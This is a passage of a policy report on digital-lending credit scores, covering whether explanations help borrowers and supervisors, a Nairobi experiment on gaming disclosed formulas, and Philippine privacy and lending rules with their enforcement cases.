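A survey of randomly chosen applicants, including those refused loans, would show how common harassment is without relying on complaints. It should record whether each lender was licensed. Regulators could also publish the number of complaints per 10,000 loans, broken down by type of complaint and whether the lender was licensed, at least for lenders whose loans they can count.

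Researchers cannot identify wrongful refusals from a survey, so they need lenders' records of scores, decisions, prices, and applicants' sex and region, as well as random approvals like those in Nigeria and Kenya. Outsiders would struggle to collect such data by posing as borrowers. Akanji and colleagues could not complete applications in the apps because lenders require identity documents, local phone numbers and bank accounts.

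Old loan records could help show how much contact lists help lenders score borrowers and how much they help lenders coerce them. A lender that has lost access to contacts could use those records to refit its earlier model without contact data, then estimate how many more defaults to expect from the less accurate score. If actual defaults rose by much more than that, and nothing else had changed, the lender had probably been relying on borrowers' fear of exposure.

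## Whether explanations help borrowers and supervisors

Explanations could expose some of the unfair scoring that complaint figures miss, but only if applicants can understand and use them and supervisors can trust them.

### What applicants understand

Software can now clearly explain why a loan was refused. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes an explanation that the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for an applicant in a widely used German credit dataset. The explanation puts the estimated risk at 70%, against a limit of 25%, and gives the length of the loan as the main reason. The applicant had asked for 48 months, while approved applicants averaged about 18. The text matched the scoring model's figures and ranking of reasons.

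Readers can still draw wrong conclusions from an accurate explanation. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that decided whether to raise someone's credit card limit. Participants saw a chart of Shapley values, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how the result would change as one feature varied. They generally understood what each explanation showed, but when the interviewers asked for something it did not contain, they often made up a plausible answer without realising it. Some treated the shape of a curve as evidence of how important the feature was.

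The food-stall owner from the earlier examples could make a similar mistake. If the first reason given for her refusal is "irregular top-ups", she might buy more airtime, although her score depends on how regularly she tops up, not how much she buys.

Giving participants more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct their mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that points out what the current explanation cannot show before offering one that answers the user's question. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. A lender could cheaply apply part of this idea by adding a sentence to each refusal, such as "This list does not show what would get you approved."

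Evidence is mixed on which explanation format works best. According to a summary of user studies in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally find counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of features, especially after bad news, but a counterfactual that does not fit their needs may be worse than a list. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants judged loan applications with an AI system's help, and counterfactuals tended to lower their understanding of the information on the screen. Twelve participants found rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, while eight praised feature-based explanations and six praised counterfactuals. These numbers are too small to rank the formats.

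*The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports experts' views on explanations under EU data protection law. The experts expected average consumers to struggle with a format that suggests one change in the person's circumstances, partly because it left unclear how any other change would affect the decision.

None of these studies tested people whom a lending app had just refused. Someone who urgently needs money might read an explanation less carefully than a volunteer would, or more carefully because the answer matters to her.

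### True reasons that applicants cannot use

Some true reasons for refusing a loan are ones the borrower cannot change. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) uses the invented case of Cora, a 57-year-old whose bank refuses her a loan of 14,318 dollars. One possible explanation is that the bank would have refused her even 1,397 dollars because of her age. Cora cannot change her age, but she can avoid wasting time on an application for a smaller loan. She might also have grounds for a complaint if the law forbids age discrimination.

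Borrowers can address other reasons for refusal, but not quickly enough. If the food-stall owner needs to buy stock today, regular top-ups would take weeks or months to show in her records, and repaying another loan would take money she does not have. A different app might approve her within seconds, so she may borrow there before she finishes reading the refusal. Even if she follows the advice, a lender that refits its model every month may be using different criteria by the time she reapplies.

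A refusal can also have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with three open loans and anyone who has missed a payment in the past year, and the food-stall owner falls into both groups. The lender could truthfully tell her that her open loans were enough for a refusal, but it would still refuse her if she repaid one of them.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests AI-written refusals for this problem. It rates separately whether the stated reasons are true and whether changing exactly those facts would reverse the decision. A duty to give "the main reason" requires only that the reason be true. Regulators could instead require lenders to state every ground that was enough by itself for refusal.

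If applicants can check the reason for a refusal, contesting it is easier than changing their habits to get it reversed. An applicant can check the number of loans she has, for example, but not whether the lender calculated a device signal correctly. About 29% of Kissht's refusals of repeat applicants were based on debts, repayments to other lenders or bank transactions, which borrowers could compare with their own records. Requiring lenders to give reasons could help these borrowers even if nobody found a good way to explain the model scores.

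### How disclosure lets applicants game a score

Lenders object that borrowers who know which factors affect their credit scores will change them without becoming more likely to repay. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) recounts a 2015 news story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approval patterns for months, then took 30,000 dollars from the lender in one day. The story shows that gaming is a real threat and that secrecy does not always prevent it.

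The three researchers measured gaming in a field experiment in Nairobi. They recruited 1,557 people to install an app that recorded phone use much as a lending app does. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid people according to traits that the app predicted, such as income, and compared the predictions with survey answers. The experiment had three stages:

1. In some weeks, participants received a flat payment, which let the researchers learn which phone habits normally go with each trait.
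2. In other weeks, the app paid for a single habit, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change it.
3. Finally, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners. Some saw only this goal, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour.

The researchers used the second stage to build formulas that anticipate gaming. They assumed that each further change in a habit costs a person more effort than the last. If a formula pays β for each extra call or text and the effort of adding Δ of them is worth ½cΔ², the person's gain is:

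gain = βΔ − ½cΔ²

This is largest when Δ = β / c. The estimated c was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A typical participant paid half a cent for each would send about 14 extra texts but make only one extra call.

A standard model chooses the weights that best predict a trait from normal behaviour, x. The robust model chooses the weights that predict it best after people have responded to them:

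minimise the average of [trait − α − β(x + β / c)]²

Here α is a constant. If everyone added the same 14 texts, the lender could subtract them. The damage comes from differences in how easily people can game a formula. Those at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as those at the 10th. The robust model therefore tends to rely less on habits that are easy to fake. In the formula for high earners, it cut the penalty for each text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 cents, but lowered the reward for each call only from 0.625 to 0.542 cents.

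The table shows the typical error in the payments across all the traits, in dollars. The average payment was between 3.50 and 4 dollars.

| Model | Formula kept secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Robust | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard model's error by 23%. The disclosed robust model's error was 9.3% higher than the secret standard model's, though the margin of error ranges from about 1% to 18%. Participants needed to see the formula to game it effectively. When they saw it, 75.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 38.5% when they did not.

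These percentages may not apply to lending. Phone habits explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and nobody in the experiment could default. The formulas had at most three features, but people in focus groups still struggled with decimals, according to the online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026). The app therefore offered "3 Ksh per 10 text messages" instead of 0.3 shillings per message. Few borrowers could use a full formula with 400 features.

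Most explainability rules would reveal much less than the experiment did. A refused applicant who receives three reasons does not learn their weights or the cut-off. Applicants could share what they learn or pay someone who had worked out the rest, but requiring lenders to give reasons still helps fraudsters less than publishing the formula would.

Before ordering disclosure, a regulator could also estimate how much damage it would do. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the same research, points out that this requires measuring how easily people can change each habit, but not revealing which habits the model uses. In the later results, the forecast for the disclosed robust model was close, at 4.02 dollars against an actual 4.13. But the forecast for the disclosed standard model was 7.78 dollars, far above the actual 4.64, so regulators should be wary of lenders'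 predictions of the damage.

### Features that lenders can disclose more safely

Lenders can also respond to gaming by scoring applicants on features that are hard to fake, or on features that make applicants safer borrowers when they improve. Björkegren and colleagues compare the second kind to an exam that encourages students to learn. For example, an applicant who repays another loan to improve her score also reduces her debt. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, wanting larger digital loans was among the top five reasons people gave for keeping savings in mobile-money accounts. If they keep those savings, they may be better able to repay.

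But a relevant feature can still be easy to fake. A customer could borrow money for a day to inflate her balance. In the United States, some companies charge a fee to add people, in name only, to a stranger's well-maintained credit card account, which improves their credit record. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) cites an estimate that one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment, although their repayment behaviour stays the same.

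Lenders have the strongest case for secrecy about the exact weights they give to habits that are easy to fake, such as texting. They have a much weaker case for not telling an applicant that her debts or missed payments counted against her. A lender that used only features that are hard to fake, such as these, would have less to keep secret, but it might also have little information about people who have never borrowed.

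### When explanation methods disagree

A supervisor can study the whole model but still has to choose a method for explaining it. Suppose the lender with two grounds for refusal uses a model that estimates a 40% chance of default for anyone with three open loans, a missed payment or both, and 10% for everyone else. The food-stall owner has both. Three common methods give different accounts of her 40%, using someone with neither problem as the baseline:

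| Method | Three open loans | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Adds 15 points | Adds 15 points |
| Removing one feature at a time | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
| Counterfactual | Must change | Must change |

Removing either the loans or the missed payment alone leaves the estimate at 40%, because the other is enough to keep it there. The arithmetic is correct in every method, but the methods measure different things. An inspector who saw only the second row might conclude that neither problem mattered.

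*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) documents such disagreements on real German credit data for three types of model, including logistic regression.

Tests of the explanations can also give conflicting results, so they do not settle the matter. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several ways of checking whether an explanation reflects what a model does. One test keeps only the stated reason and checks whether the result holds. Another removes it and checks whether the result changes. The explanation "You have three open loans" passes the first test, because the loans alone produce a 40% estimate, but fails the second.

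Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right test depends on the explanation's purpose. They examined one bank's proposed method for choosing the "principal reasons" that US lenders must state in notices refusing credit. They found that the purpose of the notices justified some of the bank's choices but did not settle others. A regulator that only requires "accurate" explanations would leave the same choices to lenders. If the aim is to help applicants qualify next time, the second test is more useful, because it shows whether fixing the stated problem would make a difference.

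### Innocent-looking explanations of biased models

A lender could exploit this ambiguity. By 2020, researchers had shown that people can manipulate a model to give plausible but misleading explanations, which can make a biased model appear harmless.

A dishonest lender could hide its use of religion by exploiting how many explanation programs work. These programs change an applicant's data repeatedly and record how the model responds, which creates artificial applicants with unlikely combinations of features. The lender could program its model to recognise these artificial applicants and score them by income and debts, while scoring real applicants by religion. The explanation would then list only income and debts. A simpler trick is to replace religion with a close proxy, such as neighbourhood, and report the proxy as an ordinary sign of risk.

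*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reports that research from 2022 found that explanations produced after a decision fail when the parties have opposing interests, because they are ambiguous and open to manipulation. Shanklin and colleagues note that this ambiguity can let a provider select explanations that are difficult to contest. This research does not measure how often lenders mislead anyone, but it means that a supervisor should not accept a reassuring chart as proof that a model is fair.

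A lender's explanation can be unreliable even when the lender is honest. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can produce drastically different explanations. Two applicants with nearly identical records could therefore receive different reasons for the same refusal. The researchers also warn that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

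### What the Financial Stability Institute proposes

*Managing explanations* comes from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. It reviews guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Many do not mention explainability but imply it by requiring clear documentation and independent validation. They also require closer checks on riskier models and count complexity as a risk, so the models that are hardest to explain need the most explanation.

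Models bought from outside firms make this harder. In a 2024 UK survey, half of respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used because it came from third parties. The UAE's standards treat an outside model as unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it, while Japan's principles accept validation based on the best information available. A rule like the UAE's could prevent an Indonesian lender from using a purchased score if the seller provides little more than the number.

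Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend that firms use several explanation methods together and set higher standards for decisions with serious consequences. Regulators could also require firms to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one. More controversially, regulators could allow some models that fall slightly short of the explainability standard but perform much better than simpler ones. In return, firms would have to accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic shut-offs.

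This compromise suits a supervisor worried about a bank's losses better than one worried about unfair refusals. A model can predict defaults more accurately overall and still be less accurate for women or for people outside Java. Similarly, the existing guidelines do not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to the customers its models affect, so a lender could satisfy its supervisor without telling refused applicants anything.

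The proposals also depend on people who can judge what firms submit. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say training these people is "no trivial task", because even simple models can be hard to follow. They cite a theory that people can understand only about seven rules at a time, and a model built from hundreds of decision trees contains far more.

### Testing outcomes instead

A regulator can also check how a lender treats people without understanding the lender's model. It can compare results between groups in the lender's records, or submit pairs of test applications that differ only in one characteristic, such as sex.

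| Check | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by group | All applications, decisions and applicants' groups | The groups may differ in actual risk |
| Price by group | Fees, interest, loan terms, estimated risk and borrowers' groups | Leaves out refused applicants |
| Default by group | Repayments linked to scores and borrowers' groups | Refused applicants have no repayment record |
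| Matched test applications | Test identities, bank accounts and phones with realistic histories | Expensive, and lenders may detect them |
| Explanation of the model | The model, its training data and its documentation | May be misleading or impossible to follow |

The first three checks work best together. A gap in approval rates between women and men might reflect a difference in risk, so the regulator also needs the earlier comparison of defaults among those who only just qualified. A lender could hide the result by falsifying its records, but not by giving a misleading explanation.

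Besides applicants' sex, lenders would have to record any other group the regulator wants to compare. Region is easy to record because it is part of an applicant's address. Records of caste or religion would be riskier, because a lender or a hacker could misuse them. A regulator could instead ask a sample of applicants directly and link their answers to the lender's decisions.

Matched applications avoid the problem of differences in risk, but they require many attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between approval rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a regulator needs roughly this many applications per group:

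n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If approval rates were 30% and 20%, the regulator would need about 290 applications per group. For a lender that approves as few new applicants as Kissht, it would need more, about 1,500 per group if the rates were 11% and 8%. Close matching can reduce these numbers, but each tester would still need a phone with months of believable activity, as well as identity documents and a bank account, requirements that prevented Akanji and colleagues from completing applications.

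A cheaper option is to make the lender run pairs of matched applications through its model while an inspector watches. Changing only the applicant's sex would reveal little if the model doesn't use it, so the applications would also need to differ in likely proxies for sex, such as the number of phone contacts. The inspector should also rerun some past applications. If the results don't match the original decisions, the lender may be demonstrating a different model from the one it uses.

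Outcome tests can reveal that a lender treats groups differently, but they do not identify the cause. An inspector who finds unjustified refusals of women could use Shapley values to look for the features responsible, then order the lender to remove or correct them. The inspector could then repeat the outcome test on new applicants to check whether the change had worked.

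## Rules and enforcement in the Philippines

Philippine lenders have had two of the four explanation duties since 2020. They must tell borrowers when they use automated scoring and what kinds of data they consider. The privacy regulator, the NPC, imposed both duties in a circular it issued mainly in response to harassment. Neither the NPC nor the SEC appears to have punished a lender for breaching either duty, although both have acted against lenders that harassed borrowers or ran unauthorised apps.

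### What Circular 20-01 requires

The National Privacy Commission's *NPC Circular No. 20-01* (2020) applies to lending and financing companies, including those that lend without the SEC's permission, and to the service providers that handle data for them. Banks fall outside its definitions but remain subject to the Data Privacy Act. These are the clauses that matter most for scoring:

| Clause | What the lender must do | Type of rule |
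|---|---|---|
| 3(A)(2) | Tell borrowers about any profiling, automated decision or credit scoring before their data enter the system, or at the next practical opportunity | Notice duty |
| 3(A)(3) | Disclose the categories of data it considers when approving or refusing a loan | Data-category duty |
| 3(A)(4) | Have procedures for answering borrowers' questions | Complaint handling |
| 3(C) | Collect only the data it needs to identify borrowers, judge their creditworthiness and prevent fraud | Principle |
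| 3(D)(1)–(2) | Request only necessary app permissions, and prompt borrowers to turn them off afterwards | Principle |
| 3(D)(4) | Not harvest contacts for debt collection or harassment, and let borrowers enter references of their own choosing | Specific ban |
| 3(F) | Set reasonable limits on how long it keeps the data of refused applicants | Principle |

A lender could meet the first two duties with a short text: "We use automated credit scoring. We consider your identity documents, your device, your location and your payment history." If the lender then refused the food-stall owner from the earlier examples, the circular would not entitle her to a more specific explanation, such as that her irregular top-ups had counted against her or that the lender had confused her with someone who had three other loans.

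The borrower could ask why, and Clause 3(A)(4) requires the lender to have a procedure for handling her question, but it does not require the answer to include a reason. The data-category duty also covers only decisions to approve or refuse, so it would not clearly apply if the lender approved her but used the same data to offer a smaller loan or charge a higher fee.

The circular also does not require lenders to explain their models to supervisors. Lenders do not have to document or validate their models, or file anything about them with the NPC. Clause 3(F) could even make inspection harder, because it sets no minimum period for keeping refused applicants' data. It protects privacy by barring lenders from keeping that data indefinitely for undefined future use, but a lender could delete refused applications quickly and leave an inspector with none to compare.

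A lender that buys a score from another firm still has these duties. Under the circular, it remains responsible for data processing that it outsources, and it must make the provider's details available to borrowers.

### The manipulation exception

Lenders must disclose the data categories, but they decide how much detail to give. To prevent people from manipulating the evaluation, they may adopt "reasonable policies determining the minimum information and manner of disclosure".

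The circular does not define a category, which leaves lenders a lot of room. "Information from your device" and "how regularly you buy airtime" could both count as categories. The first description is almost useless to an applicant, while the second might help her improve her score or fake a better one. To punish a lender for vagueness, the NPC would have to show that the lender's disclosure policy was unreasonable, and the circular gives no examples of unreasonable policies.

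The exception is probably wider than it needs to be to prevent gaming, since participants in the Nairobi experiment had to see the formula to game it effectively. The National Privacy Commission (NPC) could publish standard categories, such as airtime purchases, installed apps and location, and have each lender mark the ones it uses. This would reduce the lender's discretion without revealing any weights.

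### Reading contacts for scoring

Clause 3(D)(4) bans using harvested contacts for debt collection but is less clear about scoring. It forbids accessing or copying contacts "for use in debt collection or to harass", while another clause allows any permission necessary for judging creditworthiness. A lender could therefore claim that it reads contacts only to calculate a score.

In a joint press statement, the National Privacy Commission (NPC) and several industry groups condemned apps that stored borrowers' contact lists and photo galleries "ostensibly to evaluate their creditworthiness", and called the practice unnecessary. The statement does not bind lenders in the way a circular does.

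In December 2022 the National Privacy Commission (NPC) amended the rules through *NPC Circular No. 2022-02*. The amendment kept both explanation duties, according to Mondaq's *NPC amends guidelines on processing data for loan transactions*. It also allowed apps to process contact lists unless the processing was unconstrained, excessive or disproportionate. For example, an app may let a borrower pick a reference or guarantor from her contacts. The lender may contact the reference only to verify the borrower's identity and information, and may pursue the guarantor for payment only if the guarantor separately agreed to the role.

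Restricting how apps use a borrower's contact list is more convenient for borrowers than banning access completely, but it is harder to police, because an inspector has to find out what the app does with the list, not just whether it requests access. A lender could make inspection easy by building a screen that sends the lender only the contact the borrower picks.

The amendment also requires lenders to give the NPC the names of all their publicly available apps. That helps the NPC find apps to test, though a company that hides apps from the SEC may hide them from the NPC too.

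### The SEC's rules before August 2026

The SEC's main rule on harassment is Memorandum Circular 18 of 2019, which prohibits unfair debt collection, including mass messages to a borrower's contacts and public shaming. According to CLTV36's *SEC, DICT, NPC remind online lending platforms to uphold borrowers’ data privacy*, Memorandum Circular 19 of the same year requires companies to disclose the lending platforms they operate. Neither the ban on unfair collection nor this disclosure requirement involves explaining a credit score.

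From 5 November 2021, the SEC also stopped companies from launching new platforms. This moratorium limited the number of legal apps but did not change how lenders scored people, and it gave companies that wanted more apps a reason to run them secretly.

In March 2026 the SEC, the NPC and the Department of Information and Communications Technology issued a joint advisory after many reports of harassment. They told platforms not to access contact lists or contact anyone except guarantors, according to BusinessWorld. Read literally, this is stricter than the 2022 amendment, which lets borrowers pick references from their contacts. The advisory was a reminder of existing law, so it probably did not withdraw that permission, but a lender could reasonably be unsure whether to follow the advisory or the amendment.

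The agencies also warned borrowers about app designs that trick people into granting too much access (Newsbytes.PH, *SEC, DICT, NPC warn online lenders against data privacy abuses*, 2026). Neither news account mentions any instruction about scoring.

### Memorandum Circular 20

The SEC replaced the moratorium with Memorandum Circular 20, which it issued on 7 July 2026 and which took effect on 1 August. ACCRALAW's *A Controlled Reopening of the Online Lending Industry* describes its main requirements:

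- A lending company needs 10 million pesos (roughly 170,000 dollars) in paid-up capital for each platform, and a financing company needs 20 million.
- No company may have more than five platforms.
- A newly formed company receives one licence covering its offices and all its platforms, so a violation on one app can cost it the right to operate any of them.
- The borrower must expressly confirm the final terms before the lender pays out, and the lender must keep a time-stamped record of this.

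The SEC counts platforms by the name or brand that borrowers see, so a company that runs five apps on the same software under five names has five platforms. The circular also prohibits companies from using rebranding, outsourcing or restructuring to avoid the requirements.

ACCRALAW reports that companies already operating platforms have twelve months to meet the capital requirement. However, BitPinas' *SEC Lifts Five-Year Moratorium on New Online Lending Platforms* reports that existing companies need to comply only if they expand.

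Recorded confirmation should help with one common abuse. A lender that approves the food-stall owner for 100 but deducts a fee of 20 must show her beforehand that she will receive only 80, along with the effective interest rate, the charges and the payment schedule. It must also record her confirmation before sending the money. An inspector can check this fairly easily by asking for that record. But the rule concerns the price of a loan, so it does not help applicants whom the system refuses.

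Circular 20 could have had a larger effect on scoring. The SEC's first draft, published in March, would have banned lenders from accessing or scraping contact lists, social media contacts and messaging records on a borrower's phone, according to The Manila Times' *SEC looking to end online lending platform moratorium* (2026). As reported, the ban was not limited to debt collection. It would have closed the gap in the NPC's circular and might also have stopped lenders from using text alerts to reconstruct people's finances, as the Kenyan start-ups did.

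It is unclear whether the final version kept the ban. A revised draft in June generally kept the privacy and collection rules but refined some of them, according to SyCip Salazar Hernandez & Gatmaitan's *SEC Revises Recent Draft Circular On Online Lending Platforms* (2026). ACCRALAW's account of the final version covers the treatment of contacts in some detail. For instance, people on a borrower's contact list are not liable for the debt unless they agreed to this in writing. But the account mentions neither a ban on scraping nor any requirement for scoring models. The shorter accounts by BitPinas, Fintech News Philippines and *SEC reopens online lending registrations* (2026) do not mention them either. A summary can leave out a clause, so these omissions are only weak evidence that the SEC dropped the ban.

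The pause in registrations that began on 29 October complicates the new system. The SEC also stopped accepting changes to existing platforms' recorded details, FintecDaily reports, so its records may become outdated. Companies that do not want to raise enough capital for all their platforms have until late January 2027, 180 days from August, to reduce the number. One industry participant expected the pause to revive the buying and renting of licences. That would make it harder for borrowers to know who is lending to them.

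### What the NPC has punished

The NPC's best-documented cases against lending apps concern contact lists. The sections in the table are those of the Data Privacy Act.

| Date | Company and app | Legal ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | FCash (Fast Cash), after a borrower's complaint | Sections 28 and 31: processing for unauthorised purposes and malicious disclosure | Damages of 15,000 pesos and referral for prosecution; Court of Appeals reversed in 2023; Supreme Court reinstated in 2025 |
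| December 2020 | Fynamics (PondoPeso) | Section 25: unauthorised processing | Referral for prosecution |
| February 2021 | FCash (Fast Cash), on the NPC's own initiative | Sections 25, 28 and 31 | Referral for prosecution; NPC refused to reconsider in April 2022 |
| August 2021 | Populus (Pesopop), on the NPC's own initiative | Alleged breaches of Sections 11, 16 and 25 and of the circular's contact ban | Temporary ban on processing personal data |

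The National Privacy Commission (NPC) also charged executives of Unipeso, which ran the Cashlending app, according to Rappler's *National Privacy Commission charges execs online lending apps*. In 2021 it ordered Google to remove four lending apps from its Play Store, Conventus Law (2021) reports. In May and June 2022 the NPC decided cases it had brought against the operators of JuanHand and Cashalo.

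The Fynamics case shows how a rule limiting data to its declared purpose can work where a duty to explain credit scoring would not. The National Privacy Commission (NPC) recommended prosecuting the company and its directors, as it announced in *Online Lending Firm Found Criminally Liable for Violating Data Privacy Law* (2021). Fynamics had kept contact lists for longer than its declared purpose allowed and used them to collect debts, according to BusinessWorld's *NPC recommends prosecution of Fynamics Lending*. The NPC did not need to know whether the contacts had improved the company's credit scores to recommend prosecution.

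When the NPC refers a case, it sends the file to the Department of Justice and recommends prosecution. A company can therefore lose its case at the NPC and still be far from a conviction or criminal penalty.

Grace Trimillos's case against FCash took even longer. She complained in July 2019 that the company had read her contacts and told her friends and colleagues about her loan. Some received messages claiming they were her guarantors. FCash attended a conference with her at the National Privacy Commission (NPC) but never filed an answer. The NPC ruled for her, but the Court of Appeals dismissed the case because nobody had authenticated her screenshots of the messages.

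In *Grace M. Trimillos vs. FCash Global Lending, Inc* (2025), the Supreme Court of the Philippines restored the NPC's decision in August 2025, just over six years after Trimillos complained. The award was worth roughly 250 dollars. The court held that FCash had objected to her screenshots too late, although it agreed that she had not authenticated them properly. That holding is narrower than a column in the Daily Tribune (2026) suggests when it calls the case a landmark ruling that squarely addressed the shaming of borrowers. A lender that ignores the NPC can no longer expect to win later by challenging how evidence was authenticated, but one that objects in time might still defeat a borrower with the same evidence.

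The NPC can avoid some of these difficulties by investigating on its own initiative. In its second FCash case, its investigators examined the app's permissions and privacy policy themselves, according to the National Privacy Commission's *In re* (2022). FCash objected that borrowers had already filed complaints and some had settled. The NPC replied that it was pursuing the state's interest in privacy, which a private settlement could not resolve. Settlements may compensate borrowers sooner, but they end cases without a ruling on what the law requires.

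The NPC held FCash's directors responsible for gross negligence because they had failed to act on widespread privacy complaints, which numbered 166 by July 2019. The decision was dated February 2021, but the company's lawyer did not receive it until a year later.

### What the SEC has punished

The SEC's sanctions since 2025 fall into two groups: those for unfair collection and those for operating without permission.

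| Date | Company or app | Legal ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Seven lenders | Not registered | Shutdown |
| February 2026 | Umeta | Undisclosed platforms, breach of the moratorium and unfair collection | Order to stop unauthorised platforms |
| February 2026 | Myloan | Unfair collection | Fine of 50,000 pesos |
| June 2026 | HC Consumer Finance | Unfair collection | Fine |
| June 2026 | Delisha | Undisclosed platforms and unmet reporting and fee requirements | Registration and licence revoked |
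| July 2026 | Bridge Cash | Unauthorised activity | Order to stop |
| November 2026 | Peso Flow | Unauthorised lending under a registered company's identity | Order to stop and take down its website |

Umeta's case involved both kinds of violation. The SEC received more than 300 informal complaints about the company's collection practices in about a year, and five became formal proceedings, according to Manila Bulletin's *SEC orders Umeta to stop unauthorized online lending platforms* (2026). The SEC also called the company's use of several unrecorded platforms "a calculated evasion of supervision".

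Delisha received the heaviest penalty in the table. The SEC revoked its licence for breaches that officials could establish largely from their own records (Romero, *Delisha Lending shut down by SEC*, 2026; Newsbytes.PH, *SEC revokes firm's license over undisclosed online loan apps*, 2026). Officials can compare the apps a company has disclosed with those it runs and check whether it has paid its fees. Proving harassment, by contrast, requires messages, witnesses and a link between the collector and the lender.

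The link between an app and a company is harder to prove when the app uses another company's name. Peso Flow used the corporate identity of a registered financing company, according to Newsbytes.PH's *SEC orders shutdown of online lending platform over unauthorized operations* (2026). A borrower who followed the official advice to check for a registered company could still have chosen Peso Flow. Manila Bulletin's *SEC shuts down Bridge Cash online lending app over fraud allegations* (2026) describes another order against unauthorised activity, this time by Bridge Cash.

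The Myloan fine, reported in MEXC's *SEC fines Myloan over unfair collection tactics* (2026), was worth roughly 850 dollars. A lender that deducts a 20% fee from a 5,000-peso loan earns 1,000 pesos, so the fees from 50 such loans would cover the fine. A fine that small is unlikely to deter a lender that profits from threats, unless the lender also fears losing its licence.

### The closest case to an explanation duty

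None of these sanctions punished a lender for hiding that it used scoring or what kinds of data it considered. No such penalty appears in the NPC's announcements about lending apps or in news reports of SEC orders up to November 2026. The nearest case is Pesopop, where investigators accused the lender of a lack of transparency.

The National Privacy Commission's *In re* (2023) describes how investigators built the case against Pesopop. On 14 May 2021, an investigator downloaded the app from the Play Store and started to register. The app displayed a message that the user had to grant access to the phone's storage, contacts and location, among other things, "in order to check your credit score". Anyone who refused could not continue, and users could not type in a reference by hand. The investigators then examined the app's code and found that it could read the whole contact list.

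Pesopop's message came close to satisfying the notice duty. It appeared before the loan application, mentioned a credit score and named some of the data the app wanted. But in the privacy policy, the lender first promised to use the data only to review credit, then claimed a right to use contact information if the borrower did not repay. The investigators argued that these contradictory statements failed to inform borrowers clearly and that Pesopop would "weaponize" the contacts for debt collection.

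They alleged breaches of the Data Privacy Act's general principles and of borrowers' rights under it, but the only clause of Circular 20-01 they cited was the ban on harvesting contacts. Even if the NPC accepted every allegation, the case would concern a misleading statement about collection, not a failure to explain scoring.

The NPC banned Pesopop from processing personal data on 12 August 2021, only 90 days after the test download. The company had not replied to the NPC, and it had already left its office when officials tried to deliver an order there. Test downloads could also show whether other apps comply with the notice duty. An official would only have to start a loan application and record whether the app disclosed automated scoring before collecting any data.

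### Are the explanation duties enforced?

Both duties are binding under Circular 20-01, and lenders whose loan processing violates the NPC's rules can be liable under the Data Privacy Act. The manipulation exception weakens the duty to disclose data categories in practice, because it lets a lender defend a vague disclosure as a reasonable precaution.

There is little sign that anyone checks whether lenders comply. NPC investigators have read privacy policies and called FCash's inadequate, but they did so while investigating the misuse of contacts. An official could download an app to see whether it has a notice, but to check that the notice lists every category of data used, the official would have to compare it with the model's actual inputs, which lenders do not have to file.

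No lender is known to have been penalized for breaching either duty. Full compliance is an unlikely explanation, because regulators have repeatedly found lenders in this industry hiding entire apps. It is more likely that nobody has looked closely and that few borrowers would think to complain about a missing notice.

Evidence that lenders changed their behaviour is also missing. Researchers could look for it by comparing archived privacy policies from before and after September 2020. If many lenders added a notice about scoring soon after the circular took effect, that would suggest the circular had some influence even without penalties. But a lender could add a broad phrase such as "creditworthiness assessment" without telling applicants anything useful.

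### Are the conduct rules enforced?

The rules on contacts and collection meet more of the conditions. They are binding, and regulators have investigated and punished violations since 2020. The Supreme Court has also upheld an NPC award, though on procedural grounds. Regulators mostly check lenders in response to complaints, so they are likely to miss harassment of borrowers who are too ashamed to report it.

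The penalties vary too much to have a predictable effect. One licensed lender paid 50,000 pesos for abusive collection, while another lost its licence for failing to disclose apps and to meet reporting and fee requirements. Lenders might reasonably conclude that operating an undisclosed app is riskier than threatening borrowers.

It is also doubtful that the rules have changed how most lenders behave. BusinessWorld reported in its article on Fynamics that complaints to the NPC about online lending peaked at 455 in September 2019, then fell during the pandemic lockdown. Enforcement could explain the fall, but the lockdown may also have changed how much people borrowed or complained. Unfair collection was still the main subject of lending complaints to the SEC in 2025, and Akanji and colleagues found many approved apps requesting prohibited permissions.

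Memorandum Circular 20 could strengthen the incentive to comply. A company that has committed 50 million pesos to five platforms has much more to lose from a revoked licence than from a 50,000-peso fine. But the threat of losing a licence will deter harassment only if the SEC is willing to revoke licences for it.

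## Rules and enforcement in Indonesia

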